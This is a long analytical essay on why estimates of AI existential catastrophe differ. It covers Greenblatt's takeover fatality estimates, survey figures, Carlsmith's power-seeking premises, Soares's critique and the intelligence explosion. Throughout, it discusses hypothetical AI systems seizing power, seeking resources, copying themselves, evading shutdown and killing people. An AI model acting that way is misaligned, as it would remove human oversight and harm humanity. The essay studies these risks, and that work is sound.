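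Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh says the two risks differ in where they start (one superintelligence or many ordinary systems), how they spread (everywhere at once or through particular sectors) and how they develop (by direct escalation or by slowly wearing down society's ability to correct itself).

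Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Fabricated media have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals can attack infrastructure through badly secured household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack causes a blackout across three continents that a healthier society might have withstood. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

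Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, so that COVID-19, for example, disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that trouble spreads quickly, but not that the damage lasts, since most economies recovered within a few years. Of the four outcomes, the story most clearly supports a disaster from which humanity may or may not recover.

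Accumulative risk fits some of the scientists' warnings better than others. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, coherent goals or a decisive advantage, and it covers Bengio's worries about democracy. It fits less well with the gradual disempowerment that David Krueger helped describe, in which the economy flourishes without us instead of collapsing. It fits Hinton's warnings worst, because he mostly fears systems that take control, which is much closer to decisive risk. In a 2023 CNN interview that Kasirzadeh cites, he said that his concerns "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, who works on AI's present social harms, and that hers were not as "existentially serious".

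The distinction also shows how much a short statement of the argument can leave out. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on Kasirzadeh to argue that this model would have to be more complicated to cover the other ways a threat could unfold. Another commentary, *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (2025), objects that the three philosophers partly neglect futures with many superhuman AI systems, in some of which humanity survives. This is a serious omission for the scientists' version of the argument, which usually involves many systems.

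### How many people would die in a takeover

Competition for resources is the strongest of the candidates because it gives AI systems a reason to harm people even after taking power. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive at the time would die. He puts the chance of extinction within 300 years of such a takeover at about 25%.

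The main danger in Greenblatt's account is industrial expansion. AI systems with no interest in people might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the biosphere apart for materials. But he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Even a very faint preference for human survival could therefore be enough for them to spare us. That preference might come from training, or from trade with aliens or other distant parties who cared about us.

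He gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least this faint motivation, and a 20% chance that it wouldn't be enough, for instance because they were impatient or locked in an industrial race with one another. So it would exist and be sufficient with a probability of

$$0.85\times(1-0.20)=0.68$$

After some adjustments, including for AI systems that care about people a good deal more, he arrives at a 15% chance that expansion causes extinction. He adds about 4% for systems that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, which gives roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

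$$0.25+0.75\times0.35\approx 0.51$$

Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and very speculative, and their inputs are guesses. They are mainly useful for showing which guesses matter. For example, weaker AI systems might kill more people while taking over, because they would find it harder to win without doing so. Dropping the premise of an overwhelming advantage therefore makes a takeover less likely to succeed but possibly deadlier. Rivalry between AI systems also has a mixed effect. Some systems might protect people, but in a race perhaps none could do so without falling behind.

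In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill every human being. Greenblatt finds it implausible that a takeover would be overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. A commenter on the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was more like 50% than 99%.

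These positions differ mostly in their estimates of the chance that AI systems would care about us even slightly. One reader who replied to Greenblatt put that chance at no more than 10–15%. Using 15% instead of 85% in the calculation above lowers the result from 68% to 12%, so people would have no such protection in nearly nine out of ten takeovers. The reader argued that getting an AI to care about people in a way we would recognize is most of the alignment problem, so developers who had managed it would probably not have lost control.

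A faint preference for human survival might also protect people less than it seems to. Suppose an AI counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it controls as a gain of 1,000. Eight billion deaths would then matter as much to it as eight million stars. A billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy of 100 billion stars, so this AI would let everyone die to gain even that small a share. Greenblatt's argument works best if additional stars matter less to an AI the more it already has. Nothing in the way companies train models shows whether that would be true.

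Value fragility implies that an AI with slightly wrong values would make a nearly worthless future. This doesn't settle the dispute in favour of Yudkowsky and Soares, because such a future could include a few billion people in a shelter whom the AI didn't mind keeping. Greenblatt expects the future after a takeover to be much less good even if everyone survives. The conclusion that everyone dies requires an AI that places almost no value on human life, has the power to kill everyone, and wants resources enough to do it. The scientists give reasons to fear each of these conditions, but they haven't shown that losing control would usually bring about all three.

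## Why estimates of catastrophe differ

Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25%. Other estimates of the probability of AI disaster range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. If disagreement over the classical premises explained most of this variation, people who accept more of the premises should give higher estimates. This is hard to check because hardly any two of the estimates are for the same thing.

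### The estimates side by side

In 2023 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely an AI catastrophe is, using three versions of the question, each answered by between 655 and 1,321 people. One version covered AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another covered only cases caused by people's inability to control AI, and the last added a 100-year limit. Most researchers gave small probabilities but a minority gave very large ones, so the means are far above the medians.

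In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety gave much higher estimates, from 5% to 95%, of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question didn't mention AI, so respondents could also count nuclear war.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared two groups of 11 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of forecasting short-range questions.

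*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes two of Hinton's estimates. Hinton said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, but in April 2024 he said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%. The higher figure is his own view, and the lower ones he usually gives allow for colleagues who think the risk is smaller. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he put the risk at 10–20% and called all such numbers a "wild guess".

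Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave his estimate in September 2026, according to The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026). According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Hubinger considers current risks low, and his 10% figure is about a future without proper safeguards.

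| Who and when | Outcome | Time span or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from inability to control AI | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, from AI advances | Within 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
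| Concerned group, May 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | By 2100 | Median 20%, mean 23.8% |
| Sceptical group, May 2023 | The same | By 2100 | Median 0.12%, mean 0.46% |
| Hinton's own view, April 2024 | "Existential threat" | None | More than 50% |
| Hinton, August 2026 | "Doom", undefined | None | 10–20% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI "could kill all humans" | Within ten years | More than 10% |
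| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years, at full speed | About 50% |
| Yudkowsky and MIRI colleagues, 2025 | Extinction | If people build superintelligence with anything like present methods | "The expected outcome" |

Bengio is missing from the table because neither his 2023 formula nor his 2025 paper supplies a number.

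### Outcomes, dates and conditions

Estimates differ partly because people count different outcomes as catastrophes. Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A world where machines ruled billions of comfortable people wouldn't qualify, though it could count as disempowerment in the other surveys. One of the 59 safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A takeover in Christiano's sense doesn't require any deaths, although Wells quotes him as thinking it "reasonably likely many people would die" during one.

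Estimates depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. In an earlier forecasting tournament, median estimates for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 were four to six times as high as those for extinction. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of catastrophe and a 3% chance of extinction, and the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. "Catastrophic" can also be interpreted very broadly. In a survey that Scribner reproduces, experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030.

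Even carefully worded survey questions can produce inconsistent answers. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than a catastrophe caused by AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet AI Impacts got a median estimate twice as high for the narrower question. A gap of five percentage points between two surveys may therefore mean very little.

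The time limit made almost no difference to AI Impacts' respondents, but it matters a great deal for the individual figures. If Hubinger's 10% a decade continued at the same rate until 2100, the total would be

$$1-0.9^{7.3}\approx 0.54$$

or 54%, about twice the safety leaders' median. He may well not accept the calculation, because someone who expects the danger to peak when superintelligence arrives would expect a lower rate afterwards.

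The MIRI statement is conditional on companies building superintelligence with present methods, so comparing it with the surveys also requires an estimate of how likely that is. Someone who gave extinction a 95% chance if companies did this, and gave governments an even chance of stopping them, would put the overall risk from this source at about 48%, which is close to Hinton's own view. Two people can therefore give similar totals while disagreeing sharply about how dangerous superintelligence would be, or very different totals because they disagree about whether governments would prevent it.

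These differences could make estimates vary several-fold, but they can't explain why Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups, who answered the same question, ended up with medians about 170 times apart.

### Who enters the field and what they have read

People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Imagine ten researchers who put the risk at 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 15.8%, much like the AI Impacts results. If only the four most worried go into AI safety, the median in that field is 30% and the mean is 35%. Selection like this could produce the whole difference between the two surveys, even if nobody learned anything about the risk from working in AI safety. The premises could still explain the difference, though, since those four may have been worried because they accepted the premises.

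Seniority matters much less. In the AI Impacts survey, 57.8% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, compared with 48% of those who had spent 20 years or more in their field.

Another explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The better respondents knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

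Even that correlation may overstate the effect of knowledge. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through a safety fellowship, who both knew the terms and worried more. Field also had participants read a short passage, in some cases one by Russell, and their opinions barely changed. Many participants also accept something like the premise without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI.

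Rosenberg and colleagues tested much more rigorously whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains scepticism. The sceptics in their study read a series of essays by Karnofsky, questioned AI risk experts and held video calls with the concerned group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project. By the end, each side could summarize the other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median estimate had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited governments' and the public's response to AI. Unfamiliarity may explain some of the scepticism among ordinary researchers, but it doesn't explain the scepticism of this group.

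### What divides sceptics from worried forecasters

The two groups agreed that AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group gave it 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450.

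This resembles the classical dispute over takeoff speed, since the sceptics expect centuries to pass between very capable AI and AI in charge. But some also gave reasons beyond self-improvement, such as AI needing strong physical abilities or a long tail of tasks still requiring people. The researchers list three other main disagreements: how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The first is close to the strong form of orthogonality, and the second is part of what a decisive strategic advantage was supposed to settle.

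The groups' estimates were closer when the questions covered more outcomes and a longer period. The median probabilities were 40% and 30% for at least one of several bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low well-being. It isn't clear whether the added outcomes or the longer period did more to narrow the gap, because both changed at once. Changing only the outcome, to the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, gave medians of 32% and 1% by 2100, which reduced the ratio between the estimates but widened the gap in percentage points.

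*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, also found that the disputes were mainly about causes and predictions, and less about moral values. If so, differing premises could explain why estimates differ.

The participants also forecast events that might happen by 2030, and how each would change their estimates. If *q* is the chance someone gives an event, *a* their estimate of catastrophe if it happens and *b* their estimate if it doesn't, their overall estimate should be

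$$P = qa+(1-q)b$$

The question closest to recursive self-improvement was labelled "AI writes AI". The median sceptic gave this event a 2% chance, and put the risk of catastrophe at 0.21% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group gave it a 10% chance. Replacing the sceptics' 2% with 10% raises their overall estimate of catastrophe from 0.102% to 0.111%, and replacing the concerned group's 10% with 2% lowers theirs from 21.6% to 20.9%. These calculations are rough because they mix medians from different people. Disagreement about whether the event would happen therefore explains almost none of the gap between the two groups' overall estimates.

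Evidence of power-seeking would shift the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe more. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown, while the concerned group gave 25%. Such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, still far below the concerned group's. By the researchers' measure, learning in 2030 whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of sceptic and concerned forecasters.

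The premises may still matter. AI could write AI without causing an intelligence explosion, and a sceptic who became convinced that an explosion would follow might change their estimate of catastrophe much more. The participants also spent only about ten minutes on most of these questions. Most of the sceptics were general forecasters, so their answers are a poor basis for comparing the classical authors with machine learning scientists.

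Hinton is a more direct counterexample, because he relies mainly on power-seeking and says little about value fragility or a decisive advantage. Yet his estimate is higher than the median among safety leaders, so dropping those premises doesn't necessarily lower an estimate. They may matter more for estimates near the top of the range, which require ruling out nearly every way people might survive.

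### Borrowed estimates

Hinton's two numbers also show how much an estimate can depend on other people's. If someone whose own estimate is 50% gives equal weight to colleagues' estimate of 5%, the geometric mean of the odds (1 and 1/19) is about 0.23, which is a probability of 19%. Hinton may not have calculated his estimate this way, but 19% is within his usual range.

In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, each group's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether its own experts would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Ngo, halved their estimates. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change in that case, but it would rise to 1% if the median superforecaster came to see at least a 5% risk of extinction.

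Deferring to experts who change their minds can be sensible, since they have probably learned something. But deference makes estimates within a group less independent, so 59 similar answers may provide much less evidence than 59 independent ones. Deference can also preserve a gap between groups, but it doesn't explain how the gap began.

### Testing whether premises matter

No published dataset seems to link belief in each classical premise to a person's estimate of catastrophe, though several come close. Among the 59 safety leaders, those who expected advanced AI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, and with so few people the 95% interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.01. Their answers were also about when advanced AI would arrive, not how fast it would take off. Field found that people who believed more strongly in emerging self-preservation drives tended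 to be more concerned about catastrophe, but measured both by level of agreement, not probability.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files contain each participant's conditional forecasts, so anyone can repeat the swap above for each person. But there were only 22 participants, and the researchers picked them for their extreme views.

AI Impacts' anonymized responses are public and cover far more people, though only 299 respondents judged the argument for an intelligence explosion. If the survey assigned its questions independently, roughly 70 to 140 of them also answered any one version of the extinction question. Comparing their answers to the two questions would take little work but would test only one premise.

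A proper test would ask the same people to give a probability for each premise, stated in plain words, and for a catastrophe with a fixed definition, date and condition. It would also ask how likely they would think the catastrophe if each premise were true and if it were false. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 reliably takes about 200 people, and separating six correlated premises would take many more. Some participants, chosen at random, should also see new evidence about a single premise, such as measurements of the returns to AI research. Otherwise researchers couldn't tell from a correlation whether believing in an intelligence explosion makes people worried or being worried makes them more likely to believe in one.

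## Whether fewer premises make a stronger argument

The concerned scientists warn of catastrophe without several of the classical premises, and each premise an argument can do without is one less thing that could turn out to be false. Suppose an argument needs five independent premises, each with an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is

$$0.8^5\approx 0.33$$

or 33%. For three such premises it is 51%.

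The shorter argument is stronger only if its three premises still support the conclusion. If catastrophe is 40% likely when all three are true, the argument supports a probability of catastrophe of about 20% (0.51 × 0.4), below the 33% of the longer argument.

Leaving a premise unstated doesn't lower anyone's estimate by itself, however. Someone who still gives the two missing premises 80% each thinks both are true 64% of the time. For that person the three stated premises make catastrophe at least 64% likely, and 0.51 × 0.64 is 33% again. A figure as low as 40% makes sense only for someone who has come to doubt the missing premises. Suppose this person gives each of them an even chance, so that both are true 25% of the time, and sees a 20% chance of catastrophe by some other route if they aren't. The chance of catastrophe given the other three premises is then

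$$0.25+0.75\times0.2=0.40$$

For this doubter, the five-premise argument provides only 13% support and the three-premise argument provides 20%. Switching to the shorter argument is sensible, but it gives the doubter less support than the longer argument gave someone who believed all five premises.

### What the dropped premise was doing

The classical argument would be just as strong without some of its premises. For example, it doesn't need the claim that a machine would want to improve itself, because companies already want to automate AI research.

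Utility maximization is harder to replace because it explained why AI systems would have goals and also helped explain why so many of those goals would be deadly. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes could satisfy both, but the two are at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy. A maximizer always has a use for more energy, so almost any goal can put it in conflict with everyone else. An agent that wants a few thousand red things and then stops is much less of a threat. Anyone who drops utility maximization therefore needs another reason to expect conflict. Michael Cohen's argument about reward provides one, but only for agents that want reward.

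The scientists also replace one route to catastrophe with several. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 66%. But routes often aren't independent. *What are the odds?* (2025) makes a similar point about layers of protection against disaster. Closing the borders in a pandemic doesn't affect how often people wash their hands, but each layer in *AI Survival Stories* comes into play only if the earlier ones fail, so the layers can't be treated as independent.

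Suppose that all three routes to catastrophe require alignment to be hard, which has a 50% chance of being true, and that each then has a 60% chance. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is only

$$0.5\times(1-0.4^3)\approx 0.47$$

Good evidence that alignment is easy would also rule out all three at once. Gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions, so adding it to a takeover scenario strengthens the case more than adding a second takeover scenario would.

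### Arguments without a sudden jump

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, examined what happens when people drop Bostrom's assumption of a sudden jump in capability. The gradual version of the argument, which Christiano and Grace defended, requires only that AI systems as a group be far ahead of people, not that one system be far ahead of the rest. Many kinds of takeoff could produce that gap between AI systems and people, so this premise is easier to believe.

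The conclusion becomes less secure, though. Adamczewski thought Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether the resulting harm would be existential. He also discussed arguments about misuse, great-power war and competition that erodes human values. None of these depends heavily on a jump, but he found that the harms they describe are rarely existential. The later arguments also tended to be less detailed than the earlier ones. That criticism is weaker now that Kulveit and colleagues have described gradual disempowerment at length and Cohen has listed the assumptions behind the reward argument.

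### Carlsmith's six premises

The most explicit argument of the newer kind is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement, very rapid progress and a single dominant actor, and tries to avoid relying on utility maximization. He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

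1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
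4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith relies much less on the intelligence explosion, coherence and a decisive strategic advantage, yet his argument has as many premises as the classical one. He has to state separately that people will want to build dangerous systems and will fail to correct them. An appendix reduces his argument to three premises and still puts the probability of catastrophe at about 5%. The number of premises is a poor measure of an argument's strength because it depends partly on how a writer divides up the same claims.

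Carlsmith regards his figure as a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. But he says he would be much less worried if any premise turned out to be false, which suggests that he considers these other routes fairly minor.

### Whether long arguments give low numbers

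Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Carlsmith's method produces estimates that are much too low. As Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, points out, people who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step something like an even chance. An argument with *n* steps then ends up near

$$\frac{1}{2^n}$$

which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% is suspiciously close to the middle of that range.

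Soares assigns probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises of the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He gets 69% for the six-premise version and suspects he hasn't fully corrected for the bias.

Soares also shows that the same method can make survival look unlikely. If survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, then multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Anyone who read both results as complete estimates would put catastrophe at 5% and survival at 22.5%, leaving more than 70% unaccounted for.

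Carlsmith replies that the survival argument is only as strong as its claim that humanity needs all three things. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for instance. He also thinks some predictions do require several things to happen, such as the prediction that lightning will strike you on New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. Stating such a prediction as a single premise would hide how unlikely it is.

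Carlsmith is right about the survival example, but Soares makes a good point about conditional probabilities. If the first few steps of a prediction come true, whoever made it probably understood something, so the later steps should become more likely. People find it hard to imagine how surprised they would be if the early steps came true, and they often don't raise their estimates for the later steps enough.

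Still, the number of steps can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, because both men gave estimates for the same three-premise version. Carlsmith explains the gap by saying that he gives significant weight to "no" on many questions where Soares is more than 90% sure of "yes". By 2022, according to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, Soares was arguing that any one of several conditions could cause a catastrophe without the others.

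### New reasons for an old conclusion

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018), then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, warned about "justification drift". He told effective altruists, a community that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, that they should suspect motivated reasoning if their interest in AI risk stayed constant while their reasons for it kept changing.

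Garfinkel later added that people who had missed serious flaws in the classical arguments might also be bad at assessing the new ones. In the discussion *AMA or discuss my 80k podcast episode*, a reader objected that people had noticed many of the flaws. Garfinkel agreed that Robin Hanson and Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. But he thought Christiano's 2018 case against a fast takeoff had done a lot to change opinions, and he saw no clear reason somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. The newer arguments could contain flaws that take as long to attract attention.

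The warning applies less to Hinton and Bengio than to people who have worried about AI since the 2000s, because Hinton and Bengio changed their conclusion as well as their reasons. Neither was known for warning of catastrophe before 2023. But their agreement with the classical authors isn't fully independent evidence, since Bengio cites Omohundro and both began warning long after Bostrom's book had made the conclusion familiar.

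Since 2023 the scientists' conclusion has stayed much the same, but they have added the intelligence explosion to their reasons, which is the pattern Garfinkel described. This may be a sensible response to new evidence, since AI's share of the research at Anthropic rose sharply during 2026. It would look worse if they dropped that reason after evidence against an explosion and remained exactly as worried as before.

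Critics also complain that short arguments are vague. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and gives an article by Bengio as one example. Such loose usage makes an argument hard to refute. If a critic shows that extinction is very unlikely, a defender can answer that "catastrophe" also covered the loss of democracy.

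Removing premises can make an argument harder to test, because it removes predictions. Bostrom's premise of a sudden jump in capability implied that people would see few serious failures before the dangerous system arrived, so years of gradually worsening failures would count against that premise. The claim that powerful AI might escape human control is, on its own, compatible with a sudden jump or a gradual rise, and with good or bad behaviour in tests, so evidence can hardly count for or against it.

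The complaint applies to the one-sentence statement on extinction but not to the scientists' most detailed work. The 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion depends partly on a quantity that economists can estimate, and Cohen's argument has six assumptions that critics can attack separately. Carlsmith chose 2070 as his deadline partly because many of his readers should live long enough to see whether he was right.

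### What Yudkowsky and Soares still rely on

Proponents of the classical argument have revised it too. In 2021 Soares still put a decisive strategic advantage at the centre of his thinking. He worried about an AI that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon, perhaps with microscopic machines it had designed, rather than one that could make money on the stock market. He thought there was only a narrow range of ability in which an AI could do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, so people would probably get few warnings.

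His reason was that a small improvement in thinking can produce a large jump in results. For example, an almost finished design for such machines doesn't give an AI almost all of their power. Carlsmith answered that technologies usually start out crude but still do something. In 1903, powered aeroplanes could fly only a few hundred feet, and it took years before they could cross the Atlantic.

But Soares did not rely heavily on AI speeding up AI research before dangerous systems existed, though he did not rule it out. He expected self-improvement to make matters worse once people had lost control of a system. So by 2021, a leading defender of the classical argument had already given less weight to the feedback loop that Hinton and Bengio would emphasize in 2026.

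Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* begins much as the 2024 *Science* paper does. According to the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, the first chapter discusses whether machines can become smarter than people and whether there is a practical ceiling on intelligence. The book then argues that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and so can't choose what the systems will want. The book keeps the strong form of orthogonality, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals. It also keeps instrumental convergence, because almost any such goal would give an AI a use for the resources people need to live.

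The book explains an AI's goals mainly by its training, since an AI that learns to succeed at difficult tasks also learns to behave as if it wants things. Like the scientists, the book uses this explanation in place of the coherence argument. Value fragility also matters less, because Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to be very different from ours rather than slightly wrong. The classical argument used a fast takeoff to explain why people couldn't learn by trial and error. The book relies more on the claim that the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to try again.

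The book's largest remaining difference from the scientists is over power. Its illustrative story follows a single AI, called Sable, until it has wiped out humanity, and its authors think people would certainly lose a conflict with a superintelligence. The book therefore keeps much of what a decisive strategic advantage contributed to the argument, which helps it reach the conclusion that humanity goes extinct more directly than the scientists do.

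### The intelligence explosion as an extra route or a requirement

The intelligence explosion strengthens the scientists' case if they can do without it, but becomes a weak point if they can't. Suppose an explosion has a 30% chance of happening and would make the risk of catastrophe 40%. If the risk without an explosion is 15%, the overall risk is

$$0.3\times0.4+0.7\times0.15=0.225$$

or 22.5%. Proof that an explosion is impossible would lower this to 15%, so most of the case would remain. But if the risk without an explosion is only 1%, the overall risk is about 13%, and the same proof would leave almost nothing.

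Bales and colleagues discuss an intelligence explosion separately from the argument about power-seeking, as only one of the ways AI systems could become powerful enough to be dangerous. Most of what the scientists wrote before 2026 fits this view. Bad goals, competition between companies and gradual disempowerment would still be dangerous if AI research never sped up.

An explosion could also make several other premises more likely at once. Carlsmith told Soares that a fast, concentrated takeoff was one of the main candidates for a common cause of this kind. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things, each with a 90% chance if there is an explosion and a 45% chance if there isn't, and that an explosion has a one in three chance. Each of the three then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying those figures gives 22%, but the correct answer is

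$$\tfrac13\times0.9^3+\tfrac23\times0.45^3\approx0.30$$

or 30%. People who estimate each premise separately and ignore the common cause will therefore underestimate the risk.

Other parts of the scientists' recent case do require an intelligence explosion. The fear that a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one depends on very fast progress, and so do the shortest timelines. To defend these claims, the scientists have to answer Thorstad's doubts about sustained acceleration. If returns to AI research diminished quickly, Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years would be much harder to defend, but this would not affect Bengio's argument that reward-seeking agents would be dangerous.
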